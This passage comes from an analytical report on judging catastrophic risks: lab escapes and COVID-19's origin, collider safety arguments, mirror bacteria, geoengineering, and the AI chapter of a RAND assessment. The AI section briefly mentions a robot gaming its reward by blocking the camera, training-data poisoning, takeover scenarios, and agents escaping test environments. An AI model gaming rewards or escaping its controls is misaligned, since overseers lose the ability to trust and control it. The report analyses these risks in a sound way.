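| Expected yearly cost, at $9–50 billion per outbreak | $210 million to $1.2 billion | $0.2 million to $1.1 million |

In yearly terms, the second estimate is about 1,100 times lower than the first. The true gap is larger, because the first is for an outbreak and the second is for an escape, which might not infect any animals. The last row of the table assumes that every escape starts an outbreak, so it overstates the cost implied by the update.

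### What produced the gap

Better design explains some of the difference. Architects had completed 65% of the design by 2012, while the 2010 plans were much less detailed. Reviewers who studied the drawings for the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Design, Operations, and Response Planning* found that the earlier design concerns had been dealt with. The architects had adopted methods proven in the newest high-containment laboratories and planned sensible routes for people, animals and materials. The reviewers agreed that such features could reduce escapes through air, solid waste and waste water.

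But DHS's analysts had not clearly included the improvements in their calculations. For instance, the architects had strengthened the building against tornadoes, but the analysts calculated the tornado risk without accounting for this, so the stronger walls contributed nothing to the fall in the estimate.

Assumptions about human error mattered more. In 2010, DHS and the Council agreed that workers' mistakes would be the most likely cause of an escape, with the virus probably leaving on clothing, equipment or another object. By 2012, DHS had decided that earthquakes and tornadoes were together about 20 times as likely to cause an escape as everyday operations were. That implies everyday operations would cause only one in 21 escapes, or about one escape every million years, although the virus had escaped from Pirbright during everyday operations just five years earlier.

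DHS got this result partly by assuming, for at least one route of escape, that its workers would make several times fewer mistakes than people with similar skills in similar laboratories. The National Research Council found little justification for this assumption. It said the error rates did not appear to come from published research or experience, and that DHS had also ignored some ways mistakes could lead to an escape.

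DHS also treated all the events in its calculation as independent. If a filter and its back-up each fail independently on one day in 1,000, both will fail on the same day once in a million days. But if a badly trained technician also damages both during the same visit once in 20,000 days, the chance of losing both on a given day is about 50 times higher. The Council thought that ignoring such connections had probably led DHS to seriously underestimate the total risk and to rank its causes in the wrong order.

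Small errors in several inputs can also multiply into a very large one. The Council found that many of the inputs DHS had called conservative were too optimistic, and said that DHS had underestimated how much infectious material could escape. If three numbers multiplied together are each ten times too low, the result is 1,000 times too low, which would account for almost the whole gap between the two assessments. Nobody has shown that this happened, and readers couldn't check because DHS did not test how much its answer would change with different inputs.

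The Council thought DHS had overestimated the risk from earthquakes and tornadoes. DHS had used a type of ground shaking that mainly affects taller buildings, which overstated the frequency of dangerous earthquakes perhaps 20-fold. It had also ignored the strength of the building and assumed that any wind above a certain speed would release all the virus available to escape. These hazards made up about 95% of the total estimated risk, so correcting the errors alone would have cut the estimate to a small fraction of one in 46,000. The Council still concluded that DHS had underestimated the overall risk, so it must have thought that the errors about people and equipment were much larger.

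DHS's estimates of the consequences had similar problems. DHS based its estimate of how fast officials would contain an outbreak largely on plans and vaccines that it expected to exist by 2020, when the laboratory was due to open. It did not consider that the disease might get out of control and become permanently established in the country. For the most dangerous human viruses, it looked only at the special risks of working with large animals. The Council said this implied that all the other work in those rooms was risk-free.

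KCUR reported that one member of the reviewing committee called the updated assessment "not trustworthy". The committee's chair, Greg Baecher, said that whether the laboratory was safe enough to build was a political decision about how much risk to accept. Congress had not asked the committee for its own estimate, so the public had only two official figures that the reviewers did not trust.

A crude count gives some idea of which estimate was closer. By 2010, Pirbright and Plum Island had worked on foot-and-mouth disease for roughly 140 years between them. The virus had escaped and infected animals at least twice, at Plum Island in 1978 and at Pirbright in 2007. In the 1978 escape, it reached animals in outdoor pens but did not leave the island. Two escapes in 140 years is about 1.4% a year. Picking two laboratories known for their leaks overstates the rate, but adding ten others with 50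 years each without an escape would still leave it at about 0.3%, 140 times the 2012 estimate. The Kansas building is much more modern than either, which might make it ten times safer, but more than 100 times safer is harder to believe when many escapes begin with human error. The laboratory held its opening ceremony in May 2023.

### Gain-of-function research

The Kansas assessments dealt with existing viruses. The *gain-of-function research* that worries governments enhances pathogens, for example by making them spread more easily or cause more severe disease. Supporters say it helps scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines, but critics say it could start a pandemic.

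In October 2014 the White House paused funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS (another coronavirus disease), and the National Institutes of Health commissioned a risk and benefit assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Its analysts modelled each step from a laboratory mistake to an infected worker, a local outbreak and global spread, and published the results in 2016.

Gryphon's analysts decided that too little was known about how often people make mistakes in biological laboratories to predict the absolute frequency of infections. They mainly estimated relative risk, comparing a modified virus with the natural strain. This works well for some purposes, such as deciding which experiments need the strictest controls, because the unknown accident rate is the same for both viruses and cancels out. Using this comparison, the analysts identified experiments that help a virus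 spread between people as a particular concern.

A relative estimate of risk can't show whether an experiment is worth doing. A change that makes a pandemic ten times as likely matters a great deal if the original chance was one in 10,000 a year, but very little if it was one in ten billion. Reviewers had found the same weakness in the American bioterrorism assessment, but Gryphon's analysts had a good reason for it, and they recommended research on human error that would help to estimate the absolute risk.

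The US government ended the pause in December 2017 and set up a special review for the riskiest proposals. The review considered only a handful of projects. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy. President Trump ordered its replacement on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect.

Trump's order stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and in other countries without adequate oversight, and paused it in the United States until officials had written a new policy. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal research grants for up to five years. The order also asked for a plan to deal with research that has no federal funding, which earlier policies mostly did not cover. In July 2025, the National Institutes of Health told researchers to suspend dozens of projects. The White House had 120 days to produce the new policy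 but missed the deadline in September 2025.

The pause reduces *N*, the number of laboratories doing the work, and so reduces the risk even if nobody knows *r* or *q*. How much it reduces the risk depends on how officials define the work to be paused. A definition that covers much ordinary tuberculosis research, for example, would stop useful work while hardly changing the chance of a pandemic. A pause also would not affect the accident rate in laboratories that collect and study natural viruses without enhancing them.

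### The origin of COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic may be the most important entry in the accident record, but nobody knows whether a laboratory accident caused it. The disease first appeared in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a market that sold live wild animals and an institute that studied bat coronaviruses. Many of the earliest known patients had links to the market, which suggests that the virus came from an animal there. But scientists have not identified an infected animal as the source, and American intelligence agencies have found no sign that the institute held the virus or a close ancestor before the pandemic. China has not shared the records that might settle the question.

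American agencies have reached different conclusions. By early 2025, their public positions were as follows.

| Agency | Likeliest origin | Confidence | Date of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Bureau of Investigation | Laboratory accident | Moderate | 2021, repeated in 2023 |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory accident | Low | 2023 |
| Central Intelligence Agency | Research-related | Low | January 2025 |
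| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Infected animal | Low | 2021, same conclusion in 2023 |
| One unnamed agency | Undecided | None given | 2023 |

Counting these assessments as votes would be a mistake because the agencies share much of their information, and the FBI and the Department of Energy reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Low confidence means that the evidence is thin or contradictory, not that the conclusion is improbable. The CIA said that both explanations remained plausible. All the agencies that had taken part by 2023 agreed that the virus was not a biological weapon, and almost all thought that nobody had genetically engineered it.

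Unlike the CIA, scientists advising the World Health Organization said in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin. They added that they could not rule out a laboratory accident without the missing Chinese data.

### When the base rate is in dispute

The origin of the influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 is disputed, as is that of COVID-19. The 1977 virus was almost identical to strains from about 1950. It would have changed much more if it had been circulating in people since then, so it had probably been in a freezer. It may have escaped from a laboratory or come from a vaccine trial that went wrong.

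Influenza and COVID-19 caused five pandemics in the 77 years from 1950 through 2026. It is disputed whether research caused two of them, so an analyst could attribute none, one or two to research.

| Pandemics caused by research | Yearly rate | Chance of at least one in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| One | 1.3% | 32% |
| Two | 2.6% | 55% |

The first row is less reassuring than it looks. Even if research caused neither pandemic, 77 years without a research-caused pandemic is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a yearly chance as high as 3.8%. The number of laboratories and their rules have also changed so much since 1950 that an average over the period may not describe the present.

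Counting COVID-19 as a laboratory accident makes an even bigger difference to expected deaths. The 1977 pandemic killed perhaps 700,000 people, or about 9,000 a year averaged over the 77 years. COVID-19 killed something like 20 million. Including it raises the average to about 270,000 deaths a year, some 30 times as many. Finding out where the virus came from would change the estimate more than better incident reports from thousands of laboratories would.

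An analyst who is unsure whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory can count it as a fraction of an accident. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that it did, she counts it as 0.3. But that probability depends partly on how often she thinks laboratories cause pandemics, which is what she is trying to estimate. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a laboratory origin after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by how strongly the evidence favours that origin over the alternative.

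Two analysts can agree that the evidence from Wuhan as a whole favours a laboratory origin for COVID-19 by two to one, yet reach different probabilities because they started with different odds. An analyst who starts at 1 to 20 ends at 1 to 10, or a 9% chance, while one who starts at 1 to 2 ends at even odds, or 50%. When they put these figures back into the accident record, COVID-19 counts for more than five times as much in the second analyst's estimate as in the first's.

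This helps to explain why Willis and colleagues, in the RAND assessment, found little evidence for judging the risk of pandemics caused by laboratories. There is a fair amount of evidence about the early steps, such as how often workers catch infections and how containment fails, but very little about how a local outbreak becomes a pandemic. The two cases that could supply it are both disputed. A shortage of evidence is a good reason to give a wide range, but it does not make the risk small. A reader who sees natural pandemics described in detail and laboratory ones in a few sentences could easily assume that the laboratory risk is small.

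Assessors could instead publish two estimates, one assuming that COVID-19 came from an animal and the other that it came from a laboratory. Many decisions would be the same under both. Even an analyst who gives a laboratory origin only a 10% chance would have to count a tenth of the pandemic's 20 million deaths, an average of about 26,000 a year since 1950. That would justify spending a good deal on inspections, staff training and the repair of old drains if these measures prevented even a small share of accidents.

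## Judging accidents that have never happened

Analysts who estimate the risk of laboratory escapes have some past escapes to count. Other feared accidents have never happened, so they have no base rate, and people might not survive the first one to learn from it. Officials then have to decide how far to trust a theoretical argument that the accident can't happen, or sometimes that it can.

### Igniting the atmosphere

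During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of an atomic bomb might set the air on fire by making nitrogen nuclei fuse. The fusion would release energy, which would heat the air nearby and start more fusion there. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller took the problem to colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division.

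In a 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. They reasoned that the reaction could spread only if each newly heated region of air gained more energy from fusion than it lost. Most of the loss comes from radiation emitted by hot electrons, which escapes because air is transparent to it.

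Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that nuclei react whenever they come close enough to touch. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at about 100 billion degrees the losses were only about twice the gains. But heating enough air to that temperature would have required completely fissioning something like a million kilograms of bomb material, and the first bomb contained about six.

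Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They also called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

They did not estimate a probability, but Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly gave one in a 1959 interview. By this account, he said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in LA-602 that could have produced such a figure. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. At three in a million, the expected death toll would have been about 7,000, given the world's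 population at the time.

### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine for smashing gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. After some public alarm, Jaffe, Busza and two other physicists reviewed the ways it might destroy the Earth. The revised version of their findings, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considers three.

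The first was a black hole that would swallow the planet. They calculated that gravity in the collisions would be about 10<sup>−22</sup> times as strong as the nuclear force, far too weak to form one.

The second was a change in empty space itself. If space is not in its most stable state, a violent collision might tip it into a more stable one, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The reviewers could judge this risk using evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have collided with one another about 10<sup>47</sup> times in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions in its lifetime. Since none of the natural collisions had caused a disaster, the reviewers put the chance of RHIC causing one below 2 × 10<sup>−36</sup>.

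The third was a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert any ordinary matter it touched. This would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough, the collider to be able to make them, and the lumps to have a negative charge. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely. They also pointed to the Moon, which has survived about 10<sup>28</sup> collisions between iron nuclei.

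The evidence from the Moon is incomplete because a strangelet made there by a fast cosmic ray would probably be moving fast too and might break up, whereas a collider could leave one almost at rest. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore looked at collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Slow strangelets made there would have ended up in stars and destroyed them, and astronomers would have seen the explosions. They used this argument to put the risk below 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> over RHIC's ten years. But the argument also fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star but last long enough to do harm on Earth.

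Kent mainly objected to the claim that these limits were reassuring by themselves. The reviewers' limits from the Moon ranged from 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> over ten years, depending on their assumptions. With six billion people alive, a chance of 10<sup>−5</sup> amounts to 60,000 expected deaths. In their first version, the reviewers' most cautious limit was ten times higher, and they wrote that it left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew that statement after Kent criticised it, and said in the revision that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. By then, according to Kent, the US government had approved the experiments, partly on the basis of the first version.

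Dar and his co-authors wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At their limit of 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> a year, the expected number of disasters over that time would be one.

These figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be zero. On the most cautious assumptions, the Moon's survival cannot rule out a risk of 10<sup>−5</sup>, but that is not evidence that the risk is anywhere near that high. Jaffe and colleagues argued mainly from theory, and they complained that no limit is possible if critics may assume "arbitrarily poor physics". Kent would reply that someone other than the physicists should decide in advance how small the risk has to be. He suggested that, to be consistent with the rules on radiation, the yearly chance of catastrophe would have to be below about 10<sup>−15</sup>, even if we placed no value on future generations.

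### Allowing for a flawed argument

Both sides were arguing about the chance of disaster if the physics was right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report can provide only this figure, and that a decision also depends on how likely the report is to be wrong. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the safety argument is sound, then

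P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed there is a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The total is

10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999 + 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 1.001 × 10<sup>−6</sup>

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The possibility of a flaw accounts for 99.9% of it, so more calculation along the same lines would hardly help. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who had studied the risk of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's larger machine near Geneva, mentioned probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup> in a talk. Using that figure in the example instead of one in a billion would lower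 the total by only 0.1%.

The correction matters only when the reported risk is tiny and the stakes are enormous. If a report puts the chance of an accident at 10%, adding one in a million barely changes the estimate.

Safety arguments about colliders have had flaws. In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. Even if such disasters were common, anyone around to consider the question would be living on a planet that had escaped. They corrected for this using the ages of planets and calculated an upper limit on the risk of 10<sup>−12</sup> a year. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory also undermined the assumptions that Frank Wilczek, one of the four reviewers, had used to explain why existing types of accelerator could not make black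 holes.

### Where the last two numbers could come from

Ord and colleagues estimated the chance of a flaw partly from the share of scientific papers that journals retract. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the share with serious errors is probably higher.

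An assessor can also examine the theory, the model built from it and the calculations separately. Calculations can be wrong even when lives depend on them. Hospital staff, for example, get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. The argument about exploding stars had around 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give it about a 0.3% chance of containing an error. Models can fail even when experts understand the theory. Designers at Los Alamos expected a 1954 hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to release the energy of four to eight million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium.

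The other number, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate and depends on what counts as a flaw. Most errors in a safety argument are minor and don't change its conclusion, so an assessor who counts every error must use a lower chance of disaster than one who counts only errors that overturn the conclusion. An assessor would overstate the risk by using retractions to estimate the chance of a flaw but assuming total failure when estimating the chance of disaster.

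Past flaws in safety arguments offer a little guidance. The conclusion of the collider safety argument still held after Tegmark and Bostrom repaired it, and many other flawed safety arguments probably reach true conclusions. But the sample is biased, because an error that destroyed the world would leave nobody to record it. Humanity survived the mistake in the Castle Bravo nuclear test, but it exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to fallout, and one of them died.

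Ord and colleagues started from an acceptable level of risk for the Large Hadron Collider and worked backwards. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must be less than 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. Even if the chance of a flaw is only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. Many physicists would consider 0.15% absurdly high for a disaster that needs several unlikely things to be true at once, and the formula can't be used to resolve that disagreement.

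A safety case is stronger if it includes a second argument that relies on different physics, because that argument can still hold if the first fails. Physicists argued that any black hole produced by the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate. If it didn't, it would probably keep any electric charge it had, so similar black holes made by cosmic rays would get stuck in the Earth or the Sun, which have survived. If the argument about charge was also wrong, either the black hole would grow too slowly to matter, or the same process would already have destroyed dense stars. If each of three independent arguments has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. A mistake common to all three would make that chance much higher.

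New measurements can help too. CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) found that data from RHIC had strengthened the case against strangelets. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* suggests paying a second team to look for flaws in the safety case. Researchers normally ignore ideas with a 1% chance of being right, which is sensible unless the planet's safety depends on those ideas being wrong.

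One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk in the example rises to about one in ten million.

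### Mirror bacteria

The theoretical argument about mirror bacteria is that they would be dangerous. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but natural organisms almost always use the same one, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. No one has made one, but chemists already make some mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

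In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be reversed. The viruses and predators that limit natural bacteria might not limit mirror bacteria either. In a passage quoted by The Independent, the group said it could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", including humans. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, traced the idea to a 1992 letter in *Science*.

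The British government's chief scientific adviser discussed the warning with experts in January 2025. The Government Office for Science's notes of the meeting, *Mirror life* (2025), record a counter-argument, that the mismatch hiding a mirror bacterium from the immune system could also stop it from invading cells or using most of the food in the body. The experts did not know which effect would be stronger, but they noted that some nutrients are identical to their mirror images and that even a little growth could do harm. They worried most about mirror organisms that live on sunlight, which would need no such food. Some existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria in patients, but nobody could treat a whole ecosystem with them.

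The notes are not government policy. The UK government took a similar position, much more briefly, in its biological security report of July 2026, which mentions mirror biology as a possible longer-term source of danger to keep under review.

The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board went further in its March 2026 brief *Mirror Life*, which called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and asked for international red lines well before anyone could create it.

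Scientists who doubt the size of the danger had more of a hearing at a workshop in Washington in September 2025. The proceedings, the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record the views of individual speakers, not a consensus. Karl Thompson said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was missing and that views varied on how mirror cells would fare in nature. Nicholas Adams, who co-chaired the planning committee, thought natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating organism. Romy Chakraborty considered it too early to settle on measures for reducing the risk. Others took the danger more seriously, including Andrew Ellington, who suggested that researchers should perhaps stop short of building a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins.

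Estimates of when mirror bacteria could be created differ less than the headlines suggest. *Mirror life* (2025), a presentation by the warning's supporters, put their creation 10 to 30 years away. The UN advisers said it would take at least a decade. The British experts said it would take decades at least, though they could not rule out a sudden breakthrough. The difference matters for a government deciding how urgently to act, but all of these dates could fall within the 30 years that the American catastrophic risk assessment has to cover.

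Some of the argument is about who is making the case. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity set up to continue the discussion, asked for the Washington workshop, and eleven of the people who wrote the warning sit on its advisory committee. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate in Geneva, notes that public bodies funded much of the early science, while the campaign about its risks has links to philanthropies concerned with human extinction. These ties are a reason to want independent reviewers, but they are weak evidence that the warning is wrong, especially since some of the people who wrote it had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

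Estimates of the risk from mirror bacteria can differ widely. Suppose there is a 10% chance over 30 years that somebody creates a mirror bacterium, a 10% chance that it then escapes and establishes itself, and a 10% chance that this leads to a global catastrophe. The combined probability is one in 1,000. A sceptic who puts each step at 1% gets one in a million. There is little evidence for either set of figures. Ord and colleagues' formula applies here too, though when an argument predicts a high risk, allowing for a flaw in it usually lowers the estimate.

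Researchers could narrow the range without making a mirror organism. Speakers in Washington suggested testing how animals or laboratory-grown tissue respond to mirror molecules. Such tests would not show how a whole mirror cell would behave in soil or seawater, and the British experts thought many of the risks would remain unknown unless mirror life was created.

Governments don't need a precise probability to decide against creating a mirror bacterium. Even the sceptic's one in a million would mean about 8,000 expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone. The main practical reason to create the bacterium is to produce mirror molecules in bulk, and chemists may find other ways to do that. Banning mirror molecules too would be much harder to defend, because it would stop promising medical research even though the danger comes almost entirely from organisms that replicate.

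### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting more sunlight back into space. Most proposals would do this by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. The UN Scientific Advisory Board said in a May 2025 brief that solar geoengineering could cool the planet relatively quickly but could also have a wide range of unintended consequences.

Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet has a natural precedent, unlike mirror bacteria. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, its particles cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. Scientists can therefore check parts of their climate models against real events. They can learn much less from a single eruption about what decades of spraying would do to rainfall, or how governments would react if a drought followed a neighbour's spraying.

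The best-known catastrophic risk of cooling the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere is that the spraying might suddenly stop. The particles fall out within a year or two, so someone has to keep replacing them. If they were offsetting one degree of warming and the spraying ended, much of that degree would return within a decade or two. At the recent rate of about 0.2 degrees a decade, a full degree of warming would take about 50 years, which would give farmers and wildlife more time to adapt. A war or pandemic could stop the spraying. Seth Baum and two colleagues called this a "double catastrophe" in 2013, because the sudden warming would hit a society already in trouble.

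An assessor has to compare the total risk with and without spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Suppose that over a century spraying would cut the chance of catastrophic climate change from 5% to 2%, but add a 2% chance of catastrophe if it stopped suddenly. The total risk would fall from 5% to about 4%. An assessment of the technology alone would show only the added 2% risk, and an assessment of climate change alone would show only the three-point reduction. The American law on catastrophic risk makes such separate assessments more likely, because it lists sudden climate change and emerging technologies as separate threats.

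The comparison also depends on what else governments would do. If the prospect of cheap cooling led them to cut emissions more slowly, some of the three-point gain would disappear and the damage from stopping would grow. An assessor cannot determine how likely that is from physics or past eruptions.

### Self-replicating nanotechnology

An official review can reduce fears about a technology, as happened with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter on the scale of molecules. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that could copy themselves and, if they got loose, consume the living world. By 2003 newspapers and politicians were discussing this scenario, known as "grey goo", and the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology as a whole.

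Their 2004 report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, treated grey goo as too remote to concern regulators. The reviewers had found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanomachines were possible, and no serious effort to build them. They wanted regulators to concentrate on an existing hazard, the possible toxicity of very small particles that people might inhale. That year Drexler himself wrote with Chris Phoenix that factories built on his principles would not need machines that could survive and copy themselves in the wild, and that deliberate misuse was the greater worry.

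This evidence justified a low priority, but it didn't show that the machines were impossible, which chemists were still disputing. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that no mechanical device could place atoms as precisely as Drexler needed, and Drexler replied that he had never proposed the design Smalley attacked. In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing might achieve.

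The low priority was still reasonable because governments would probably have discovered a mistake in time. Even if the British reviewers were wrong about the chemistry, engineers would have needed years of visible progress before they could build anything dangerous, and governments could have reassessed the risk. In terms of Ord and colleagues' formula, the chance of disaster in the next few years was small even if the argument was flawed. With a collider, however, the first sign of a mistake could be the disaster itself.

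Mirror bacteria would also take years to build, so governments have time to watch for progress. But the reviewers' strongest reason for discounting grey goo was that nobody had shown it could work. That reason is much weaker for mirror bacteria, because ordinary bacteria already copy themselves and, as far as chemists know, a mirror-image version would work the same way if it had food it could use.

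## How assessments treat artificial intelligence

Reviewers could reasonably set aside the machines behind the grey goo scare because nobody ever built them. Banks, hospitals and armed forces are already adopting AI systems, but no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so assessors have plenty of evidence about the technology and very little about the disasters they fear from it.

Willis and colleagues point out in their chapter on AI that it has no physical effect of its own. Unlike an asteroid or a virus, which kills people directly, AI can do harm only through something else, such as a weapon, a power grid or a person who acts on bad advice. An assessor therefore has to describe how the AI system would lead to the harm.

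### Five routes to harm

| Route | Who or what causes the harm | Intentional or accidental? |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps an attacker | A person or group that wants to do harm | Intentional |
| AI fails in a critical system | Mistakes by designers or operators | Accidental, unless somebody tampered with the system |
| AI makes an existing danger worse, such as nuclear war | Leaders who act on what AI tells them | Often a deliberate order based on a mistake |
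| People gradually lose power to AI | Many separate decisions to hand work over | Neither fits well |
| Loss of control | An AI system acting in ways nobody wanted | Neither fits well |

AI helps an attacker by supplying information or doing some of the work. This adds most to the danger when a lack of information is holding the attacker back. Willis and colleagues note that someone who uses AI to find a harmful molecule still has to make it. The UK government's Chronic Risks Analysis warns that open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, could soon make less sophisticated attackers more dangerous.

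AI can also fail without being attacked. In a *specification failure*, the designers reward the wrong thing. Researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball by having a person watch through a camera and reward each success. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like grabbing. In a *robustness failure*, the system fails under conditions unlike those in its training. Some face-analysis programs, trained mostly on pictures of lighter-skinned people, misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

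The same faults would matter much more in a system that ran a stock market or a power grid. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in a day because of a glitch in new software. Willis and colleagues imagine AI causing such losses across a whole market before anyone could intervene. An attacker might also cause the failure, since researchers have corrupted a model by tampering with only 0.1% of its training data. If such an attack caused a blackout, the grid operator could easily record it as an accident.

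Willis and colleagues describe three ways AI could lead to nuclear war. The least likely is that a badly designed AI system in the chain of command sets off a weapon without any human decision. A much more likely one is that a system wrongly reports an incoming attack and a leader orders retaliation. A leader might also strike first because he trusts AI to find all of his enemy's missiles. A rule that only humans may order a launch would prevent the first but not the other two. In *AI in military decision-making*, written for a Swedish foundation, Garcia (2025) considers AI in nuclear command the most serious long-term risk from military AI.

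People could gradually lose power to AI without anyone planning it. A bank might let AI approve its loans, a court might let it recommend sentences, and a ministry might let it draft policy. Each decision could be sensible, yet eventually nobody might understand the systems well enough to overrule them. Benjamin Boudreaux, who worked on the RAND assessment, has called AI a possible "slow-moving catastrophe", according to a RAND newsletter.

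The assessment by Willis and colleagues contains little about the gradual disempowerment that worries Boudreaux. They list disempowerment among the slower-moving risks, but under that heading they mostly discuss a superintelligent system that takes power from humans. They find little evidence for such a takeover, though that finding has almost no bearing on the gradual process.

### RAND's reasoning in 2024

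Willis and colleagues wrote that "little empirical evidence" existed for judging how likely an AI catastrophe was or how bad it would be, and that there was little rigorous modelling to compensate. They called the risk *deeply uncertain*, meaning that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the causes fit together, what probabilities to use or how to value the outcomes. Nobody has a credible estimate of the probability of nuclear war, even without AI, and AI adds new knowledge, new points of failure and new weaknesses in computer security.

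They nevertheless found inadequate evidence that the disorder AI adds to existing problems would lead to global catastrophe within 30 years. If AI disrupted an economy or a power grid, they thought, the weaknesses of those systems and the connections between them would determine whether the disruption became a catastrophe. They also found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take power from humans within 30 years, and described scenarios of such a takeover as thought exercises.

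Willis and colleagues cite weak support for this last conclusion. Their two sources are an article about whether AI could be conscious and a paper arguing that sudden jumps in AI ability may come from the way researchers measure it. But an AI system doesn't need to be conscious to escape its controls, and it could become dangerous through steady progress. A lack of compelling evidence that something could happen is also different from evidence that it could not, and they had already said that evidence of any kind was scarce.

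They are also inconsistent about the trend. In the text, they say that uncertainty makes it hard to determine how the risk will change over the next decade, but their tables list it as increasing. Both can be true if the risk is rising by an unknown amount, but an official who reads only the tables will get a firmer message.

Willis and colleagues' most doubtful judgement is that response and recovery are "not applicable" to AI, which they justify by saying that they cannot tell how the catastrophe would unfold. Emergency planners can prepare for a long blackout without knowing what will cause it, which is the purpose of the British cause-agnostic scenarios. Willis and colleagues do suggest warnings or evacuations for supervolcanoes and asteroids, the only other threats in the assessment for which governments have no experience of the kind of recovery they would need.

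The remark about evidence describes 2024, when GPT-4 was among the best-known models. Since then, researchers have run laboratory trials of how much AI helps novices, governments have tested newer models' ability to attack computer networks, and companies have reported AI agents breaking out of their test environments. Much less evidence has emerged about the final step to catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) still noted a lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how current systems could come to threaten humanity.

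### The British analysis and the international report

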